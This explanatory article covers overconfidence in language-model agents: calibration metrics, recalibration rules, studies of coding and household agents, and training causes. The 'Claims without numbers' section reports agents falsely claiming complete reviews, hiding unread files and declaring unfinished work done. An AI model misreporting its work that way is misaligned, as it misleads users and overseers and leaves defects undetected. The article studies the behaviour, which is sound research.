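# Overconfidence in language-model agents and the recalibration of stated confidence

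## What does it mean for an agent to be overconfident?

A language-model agent is overconfident when the probability of success it reports is higher than the rate at which it succeeds. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that estimated their chance of success at 77% but succeeded on 22% of their tasks. Overconfidence matters because people and programs act on the reported probability. A company may accept an agent's work when its stated confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to an employee. When a group of models votes on an answer, the most confident model's vote may count most.

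Some remedies for overconfidence adjust the agent's stated confidence without changing its answers. They use a recalibration rule, which is any function that maps a stated confidence to an adjusted one. The rule may be a short table written by hand, a curve fitted to past results, or a correction updated as new results arrive. The best-known curve-fitting method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve.

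### Agents and the confidence they state

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, a program that writes the prompts, runs the tools the model calls for, and feeds the results back in a loop until the task ends. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them and checks its edits over many steps. Other agents use their steps to read and answer one another.

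Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the probability of being right that a model gives when prompted for it. Prompts ask for it in different formats. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate call after the answer, and its prompt defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct and 100 as total certainty. *I-CALM* (2026) asks for a decimal between 0 and 1 in the same response as the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a probability range 0.1 wide.

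Researchers must also choose when to ask for an agent's confidence. Kaddour and colleagues asked before, during and after the repair of a software bug. The estimates came from a separate agent running on the same model as the agent that did the repair, so "the agent's confidence" in that study means a model's estimate of how another copy of itself will do, or has done. Before the repair, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the record of the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch.

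A stated confidence also has to refer to a definite event, because an agent's confidence can be right for each step and wrong for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and one coin toss decides both. If each step succeeds on heads, a confidence of 0.5 in each step is exactly right. Multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the task, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, 0.5 is still exactly right for each step, but the task never succeeds. Below, confidence refers to the whole answer or task unless a step is named.

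### Confidence from token probabilities

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking it, by using the probabilities it computes as it writes. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debating agents, calls the probability of the token that carries the final answer implicit confidence, as opposed to the explicit confidence the agent writes. For answers several tokens long, *I-CALM* uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

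Token probabilities measure how strongly the model favours a piece of text, not how likely the text is to be true. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it gives the token C a probability close to 1 whether or not C is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem in a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, and published the results with that warning. On the three models they could check, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities. The researchers had to estimate those probabilities by sampling each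 question ten times.

They had to sample because many companies do not release token probabilities, and access has since narrowed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. Token probabilities are also hard to apply to a long task, because no single token represents the claim that forty steps of work will succeed. Stated confidence is more practical because it needs only a prompt.

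### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if, for any confidence p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Suppose an agent works through 100 tasks. It states a confidence of 0.9 on 60 of them and gets 36 right, and it states 0.7 on the other 40 and gets 12 right. A calibrated agent would have got 54 of the first group and 28 of the second right.

An agent that reports only two confidence values is close to realistic. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports on a scale of 0 to 100.

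A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the mismatch. It plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, so a calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. This agent has two points, one at 0.9 confidence and 0.6 accuracy, the other at 0.7 confidence and 0.3 accuracy. Both lie well below the diagonal, which means the agent is overconfident.

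The overconfidence gap is the agent's mean stated confidence minus the share of its answers that are right. Mean confidence here is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.82. The agent got 48 of 100 answers right, so the gap is 0.82 − 0.48 = 0.34.

The gap has a blind spot, because overconfidence in one place can cancel underconfidence in another. Had the agent got 42 of the first 60 right and all of the other 40, its accuracy would have been 0.82 and its gap zero, with both of its confidence values wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each group while ignoring the sign, and averages the distances weighted by group size:

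ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

For the original agent, ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34, the same as the gap, because the errors in both groups are in the same direction. For the agent whose errors cancel, it is 0.24. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues report the gap beside it.

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all 100 of the cancelling agent's answers into one group would give an ECE of zero. The problem is worse when a model's stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers, because most groups on a ten-group scale then hold few answers or none, and Dai and Wang warn that the estimates become unreliable.

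The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping the answers, is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 0.7, they add 0.09 and 0.49. The total over the 100 tasks is 36 × 0.01 + 24 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.09 + 28 × 0.49 = 34.6, for a Brier score of 0.346. This is worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by stating 0.5 confidence every time.

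### Ranking

An agent's stated confidence should be calibrated, but it should also tend to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. An agent that is right 48% of the time and states 0.48 on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are correct.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The usual formula, given in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026), counts a tie as half a win.

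The example agent has 48 right answers and 52 wrong ones, which makes 2,496 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The bet wins when the right answer is one of the 36 at 0.9 and the wrong answer is one of the 28 at 0.7, which happens in 1,008 pairs. It loses in the reverse case, which covers 12 × 24 = 288 pairs. The remaining 1,200 pairs are ties, and each counts as half a win, which adds 600. AUROC is therefore 1,608 / 2,496, or about 0.64, which is a little better than chance.

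### What a recalibration rule can change

Suppose we used past results to set a simple rule that changes 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.3. The new values are the two groups' actual success rates, so no such rule could do better on these tasks, though another might on new ones. The last column of the table shows a cruder rule that changes every confidence to 0.48.

| | As stated | 0.9 → 0.6, 0.7 → 0.3 | Everything → 0.48 |
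|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.346 | 0.228 | 0.250 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The first rule removes all the calibration error and a third of the Brier score but does not change AUROC. AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher confidence, and a rule that always turns a higher confidence into a higher output preserves that order. The 1,008 winning pairs, the 288 losing pairs and the ties all stay as they were. Song and colleagues give the same argument as a formal proof.

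A more basic limit applies even to rules that change the order of the scores. A rule's only input is the score, so it must treat all 60 answers at 0.9 alike and cannot separate the 24 wrong ones from the 36 right ones. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) split the expected squared error into three parts: noise in the outcome, information missing from the score, and error in the mapping from score to probability. Rescaling changes only the mapping error. In the example, that error is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.118, which equals the drop in squared error from 0.346 to 0.228.

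In the paper's example of hidden information, an agent states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer but is right only 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the agent perfectly calibrated and lowers its mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. Checking the units would identify the wrong answers, but adjusting the confidence can't, because every answer gets the same number.

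*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) says, "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." That is right as a rule of thumb, but ties complicate it. Many hand-written rules are stepwise and give a whole range of confidences the same output. *proxymate* (2026) points out that merging scores in this way can change AUROC. Merging usually loses a useful distinction, as in the last column of the table. It can help a little where the original order was backwards, since a tie counts as half a win and a wrongly ordered pair tends to earn less.

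Accuracy sometimes falls as confidence rises. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) examined models that call outside software, measuring confidence as the probability a model gives to its own output being true. Accuracy was about 0.75 at a confidence near 0.2, fell to 0.63 near 0.5, and rose to 0.90 near 0.8. A recalibration rule that preserves the order of confidence scores cannot correct this reversal and can at best flatten the dip.

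### Cut-points and action thresholds

The word "threshold" has two uses in this subject, and a claim about one need not hold for the other.

A cut-point is part of a recalibration rule. The worked rule could output 0.6 for any confidence of 0.8 or more and 0.3 for anything lower, which makes 0.8 the cut-point. Moving it to 0.75 would change nothing for this agent, but moving it to 0.95 would give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.3 and erase the ranking. Such a rule can be useful even when no one is deciding whether to act. In *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), several models discuss a question, a recalibration function adjusts each model's confidence, and the adjusted numbers serve as weights in a vote.

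An agent with an action threshold answers or acts when its final confidence, adjusted or not, is above the threshold, and otherwise abstains, asks, or hands the task over. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts, and selective accuracy is the share of those cases in which it is right.

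A sensible threshold for acting depends on how much a wrong action loses compared with what a right one gains. If a right action gains one unit and a wrong one loses three, acting has a positive expected value only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. With that threshold applied to its stated confidence, the example agent acts on the 60 tasks at 0.9, of which 36 succeed and 24 fail, for a net loss of 36 units. After recalibration, its confidence on those tasks is 0.6, so it acts on none of them and avoids the loss. Recalibration does not improve the ranking of the tasks. An operator could have avoided the same loss by raising the threshold on the raw numbers to 0.95, but would have needed to know that this agent succeeds on only 60% of the tasks where it states 0.9.

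## How overconfident are current agents, and does it depend on how they are asked?

The most detailed measurements of overconfidence in agents come from software repair. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real repair jobs graded by automated tests. The jobs require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. The researchers collected confidence estimates before, during and after the work, and another set based on the finished patch, using a prompt that told the model to look for bugs.

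| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate, before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate, finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate, bug-finding prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, finished patch | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding prompt | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
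| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC, finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC, bug-finding prompt | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

(Some of the mean estimates come from adding the reported gap to the success rate, so they may be a point off. The ranges are 95% intervals, where the study gives them.)

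After reviewing the finished patch, every model overestimated its success rate by more than a factor of two. Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates on solved tasks were below 0.3. Under the ordinary review prompt, a company that accepted every patch rated 0.7 or higher would have accepted 72% of the broken ones.

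The estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Most of the AUROC intervals include 0.5, and only Claude's interval under the bug-finding prompt lies entirely above it. The intervals are wide because there were only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. The best of the nine Brier scores was 0.26, also for Claude under the bug-finding prompt. Always answering 0.5 would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, and always answering Claude's true success rate would have scored about 0.20.

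### Before, during and after the work

In this study, all three models' estimates of success had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, when the models could see the solution, although the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimate before the work was 45%, with a warning that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. The reviewer of the finished patch thought the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

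The newer *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't show the same pattern. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, controlled a simulated body through 100 household tasks, such as washing its face and then eating bread. Each model listed the requirements it expected to meet and stated the probability that its list was exactly right. This differs slightly from a probability of success, because a model can be confident that it will fail, but most of the forecasts were of complete success. ECE fell for all eight models, from a range of 0.14 to 0.55 before the work to a range of 0.09 to 0.35 after it. AUROC rose for five models and fell for three.

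This may be because Yang's models had the full history of their own actions and a last view of the room at the end of a task, whereas Kaddour's reviewers had the code and the patch but could not run the tests. Ranking was also much better in the household study, with AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87 before and after the work. This is probably partly because the tasks ranged from waving a hand to chores with several ordered steps, and tasks are easier to rank when some are obviously easier than others.

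In the repair study, mean confidence fell as the agents worked. Between the checkpoints at 25% and 75% of the steps, it dropped from 0.67 to 0.47 for GPT, from 0.87 to 0.67 for Gemini and from 0.58 to 0.17 for Claude. By the last checkpoint, Claude was underconfident by 10 points, but when it reviewed the finished patches for the same tasks, its mean estimate was 61%, which was far too high. Whether it was underconfident or overconfident therefore depended on when it gave its estimate and what it could see.

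The growing doubt barely distinguished tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail, as average confidence on the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on the tasks it solved (by 0.46) than on those it failed (by 0.38). An operator who stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints and stayed there.

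Agents' confidence may become informative only near the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared confidence at the final step with average confidence over the first 70% of the run. On average, confidence rose by 15 points in runs that ended correctly and fell by 6 in runs that did not, and the gap between the two groups widened in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Kaddour's last checkpoint, at 75% of the run, would have been too early to capture most of this change.

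Yang and colleagues also separated a model's forecast of the final result from its estimate of progress so far. The forecasts became more accurate as the task went on, but the progress estimates became less accurate, and late in the task all eight models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points. The models often counted an action as progress when it had changed nothing the task required. After making this mistake, they tended to become more confident of final success.

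### Asking for bugs

In the repair study, the ordinary review prompt asked whether a patch was correct. The bug-finding prompt told the model that its job was to find problems, and asked for an estimate only after it had searched. In one task, a patch that ultimately failed added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. Under the ordinary prompt, the model saw a sensible one-line change and gave an 85% chance that the patch was correct. Under the bug-finding prompt, it noticed that a later function would still drop the new field, and gave 25%.

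This prompt lowered mean estimates by 12 to 15 points and produced the lowest ECE for every model. It also cut the share of failed patches rated 0.7 or higher from 72% to 45%. The extra searching raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

However, ECE can fall even if the model finds no real faults. When an agent succeeds on a third of its tasks but predicts that it will succeed on three quarters, anything that lowers its estimates will improve its calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the prompt lowered the estimates for working and broken patches separately. If the model is finding real faults, the estimates for broken patches should fall further.

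GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on working patches (0.11) as on broken ones (0.12), so an operator could have achieved the same effect by subtracting a constant. Gemini's estimates fell by 0.05 on working patches and 0.18 on broken ones, and Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16, so for these two models the prompt seems to have added information about which patches worked. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude), so the result is promising but needs a larger sample.

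Since the bug-finding prompt only shifted GPT's estimates, a recalibration rule should be able to do the same with less compute. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary estimates and got an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But they do not state whether they scored the curve on the same tasks they fitted it to. If they did, the 0.01 may understate the calibration error on new tasks.

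Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset to past results. The standard method makes the mean adjusted confidence equal the success rate on the tasks used for fitting, so the overconfidence gap disappears on those tasks. GPT's ordinary estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the fitted curve would be fairly flat, with most adjusted values near 0.35. When nearly all answers fall into one or two confidence groups and the overall mean is right, ECE must be close to zero. On 100 new tasks, the success rate would differ from that of the first 100 by about five points on average through chance alone, so an ECE of 0.01 on the new tasks would require some luck.

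Yang and colleagues fitted a similar curve but scored it on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided their 100 tasks into five parts, fitted the curve on four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this so that each part was tested once. After the correction, ECE was between 0.07 and 0.13 for forecasts made before the work and between 0.09 and 0.14 for judgments made after it. This was a large improvement in most cases, but ECE was still well above 0.01. The correction made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5's judgments after the work, which were already fairly well calibrated.

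They did get one ECE even lower than Kaddour's. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments of whether a single step had changed anything, ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.0003, because every adjusted score landed in the same group and the group's mean happened to match the accuracy. So a tiny ECE doesn't prove that the researchers tested a curve on its own training data. It also doesn't make the estimates useful for picking out failures, since any Platt curve with a positive slope would leave GPT's AUROC at 0.58. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that bug-finding gave GPT no benefit beyond what a simple correction could have provided.

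### Other ways of asking

The format of the answer can matter as much as the instruction. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain, using three answer formats. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain to show uncertainty, and in 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. This is a problem for recalibration rules, which need a number, although they can still correct numbers that are too high if the error follows a regular pattern. Because the study tested only one model, it is weak evidence for a general ranking of formats.

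Changing the prompt doesn't reliably remove overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all three produced estimates well above the observed success rates. The estimates still helped to rank the cases.

Another option is to ask a different model. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches as well as their own, and both models were overconfident about both sets. GPT seemed to favour its own patches, giving them a mean of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%.

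Predictions were not reliable even when the models agreed. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, counting estimates above 50% as predictions of success, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Under the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those, which is still worse than guessing at random.

### Hard and easy questions

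SWE-bench Pro was hard for all three models, and difficulty has a large effect on overconfidence. Michael and colleagues tested 11 older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models answered single questions without tools. The analysis was preregistered, which limits the freedom to pick a flattering result afterwards. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

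That nine-point gap combines sets with very different results. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, they did very well and were underconfident, except for the smallest model. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

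Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty and little else. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

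The true probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, but stated confidence rose by only 46, just over half as much as it should have. It was too high on the hardest version and too low on the easiest, so subtracting a constant cannot fix both.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence when the true probability averaged 54.2%, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case, with confidence that hardly changed with difficulty.

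Reasoning models are unlikely to be as well calibrated on software bugs as on LifeEval. Each LifeEval question states the margin of error, which indicates how hard the question is, but a bug report usually gives no such clue. The hard-easy effect probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between confidence and success in the repair study. If confidence on LifeEval rose in a straight line between the two ends, it would be about 44% for a question with a 27% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the repair tasks, but its stated confidence was 61%. The tasks and models are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap was larger than difficulty alone would suggest.

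Michael and colleagues also found that models round their confidence much as people do. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' reports were multiples of 5%, and several of these models used no other values. The figure for reasoning models was 61.1%, with a low of 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rounding to the nearest 5% leaves at most 21 possible values, which means many answers receive the same stated confidence.

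### Terminal tasks

Command-line agents show how much the gap depends on the model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Each model gave five estimates of its chance of completing a task, based only on the task's text, and the researchers averaged them. Each model then attempted the task up to 32 times, so the true success rate for a task is much better known than in the repair study, which had one attempt per task.

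The two benchmarks are OpenThoughts-TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Stated confidence in the table is the success rate plus the reported gap.

| | Success | Stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
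| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

On TBLite, the three models stated similar confidence, between 77% and 86%, but their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. GLM-5.2 stated the highest confidence but had the smallest gap between confidence and success because it solved more tasks. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, had a smaller gap than Qwen3.5-9B on TBLite, also mostly because it solved more tasks. On one task from the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both stated 88% confidence, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

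The harder benchmark widened each gap between confidence and success rate by only two or three points. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by about 20 points and its confidence by about 17. It therefore adjusted to the difficulty far better than the average model did on LifeEval, although its confidence was much too high to begin with. A correction fitted to one of these models would be wrong for another, even on the same tasks.

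Small models also had trouble recognizing failure afterwards. On a different task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes when it reviewed the records.

### Claims without numbers

Agents usually finish a job with a written report that gives no probability. The report can still be overconfident, but this is measured differently. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review a folder of files, for instance to check a billing service for security faults. The researchers compared the final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

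Across 1,140 runs, twelve models left at least one file unread 67.9% of the time. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When an agent disclosed no gap in its review, it had opened every file at most 37% of the time.

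Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users had a reason to check. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents raised the number of complete reviews, but at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading for every model tested.

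Nobody asked the agents how likely they were to be right, so none of these percentages is an overconfidence gap. They also don't measure whether the agent's conclusion is correct, since an agent can read every file and still be wrong, or skip half of them and be right by luck. A recalibration rule adjusts a number, and a claim that every file was reviewed doesn't contain one. Comparing the claim with the log is a more direct check anyway.

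The rates are also specific to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues tested the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, and chose large, nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Serious cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that automated judges found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done or hiding continuing errors, in 1.8% of real coding sessions from a public dataset. The two studies don't contradict each other, because that percentage leaves out milder cases and is calculated over many sessions in which the agent had nothing to hide.

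Developers have begun to report overconfidence when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported that they made fewer false claims of having completed tasks than earlier models. But on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

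## Why do agents overstate their confidence?

Researchers have traced overconfidence to how developers train models, whether a model treats an answer as its own, which tools an agent uses, its commitment to a course of action, and particular components inside the network. These explanations overlap, because training presumably shaped what the other experiments found. The evidence is much stronger for some explanations than for others.

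### Training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and developers reward the good ones.

Prediction training favours calibration. If the answer to some type of question is A in 70% of the examples and B in 30%, a model minimises its prediction error by giving A a probability of 0.7. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours certainty instead. On the same questions, a model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always answers A gets 0.7.

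When the reward depends only on correctness, a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model stated 95% or 20% confidence, so confident errors are penalized no more than hesitant ones. Reinforcement learning also makes everything in a rewarded response more likely, including any stated confidence. If right answers come with slightly higher stated confidence than wrong ones, high confidence therefore becomes more common. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this: when a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively related to correctness, the change that most improves accuracy worsens calibration.

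They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same question. On problems from a 2024 competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, so they counted only the error from confidence groups in which confidence exceeded accuracy, which grew from 0.312 to 0.362. This increase is consistent with the argument, though it comes from one model and one small set of problems.

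In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They averaged the results over seven sets of questions.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
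| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that reward optimisation causes overconfidence. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, partly because accuracy rose. The starting model had already undergone reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised training can repair calibration, but not that reinforcement learning damaged it. The training data also covered the same seven tasks, including questions about whether an answer was correct, so supervised training could teach the right confidence levels directly. The experiment also measured confidence from token probabilities, not from numbers the model wrote.

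*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Post-training worsened the calibration of stated confidence, which was already poor in the base models. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 after post-training, rising to 0.22 in the usual chat format. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. The stated percentages covered all four options for each question, three of which are wrong, so these last two values are not comparable with the ECE of a model's chosen answers.

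This comparison can't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training. One possible cause of overconfidence within post-training is the reward model, a second model that many developers train on human preferences and use to score answers. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Training on such scores encourages high confidence, whereas a reward for correctness alone only fails to discourage it.

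There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning need not cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, rewarding them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Models trained with PPO, an older method, made well-calibrated predictions, while those trained with GRPO made extreme ones. The cause was a single step in which GRPO divides the differences in reward between responses by the standard deviation of the rewards.

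Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model tries the predictions 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores 0.13 more than 0.7, and if it doesn't, 0.8 scores 0.41 less. On average, 0.8 loses by about 0.03, as it should. With only two responses to compare, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever their size. Now 0.8 comes out ahead on average because it wins 70% of the time, and 0.99 would beat 0.7 for the same reason.

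In a simulation, the GRPO model ended up predicting either 0.01 or 0.99 for every category of event. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real gene-editing experiments, ECE was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.036 with GRPO without the division, and 0.038 with PPO. These models were predicting outside events, not judging their own answers, so the result doesn't directly apply to agents. But Ma's and Xie's experiments both used GRPO, so some of the overconfidence they attribute to reward optimisation in general may come from the division.

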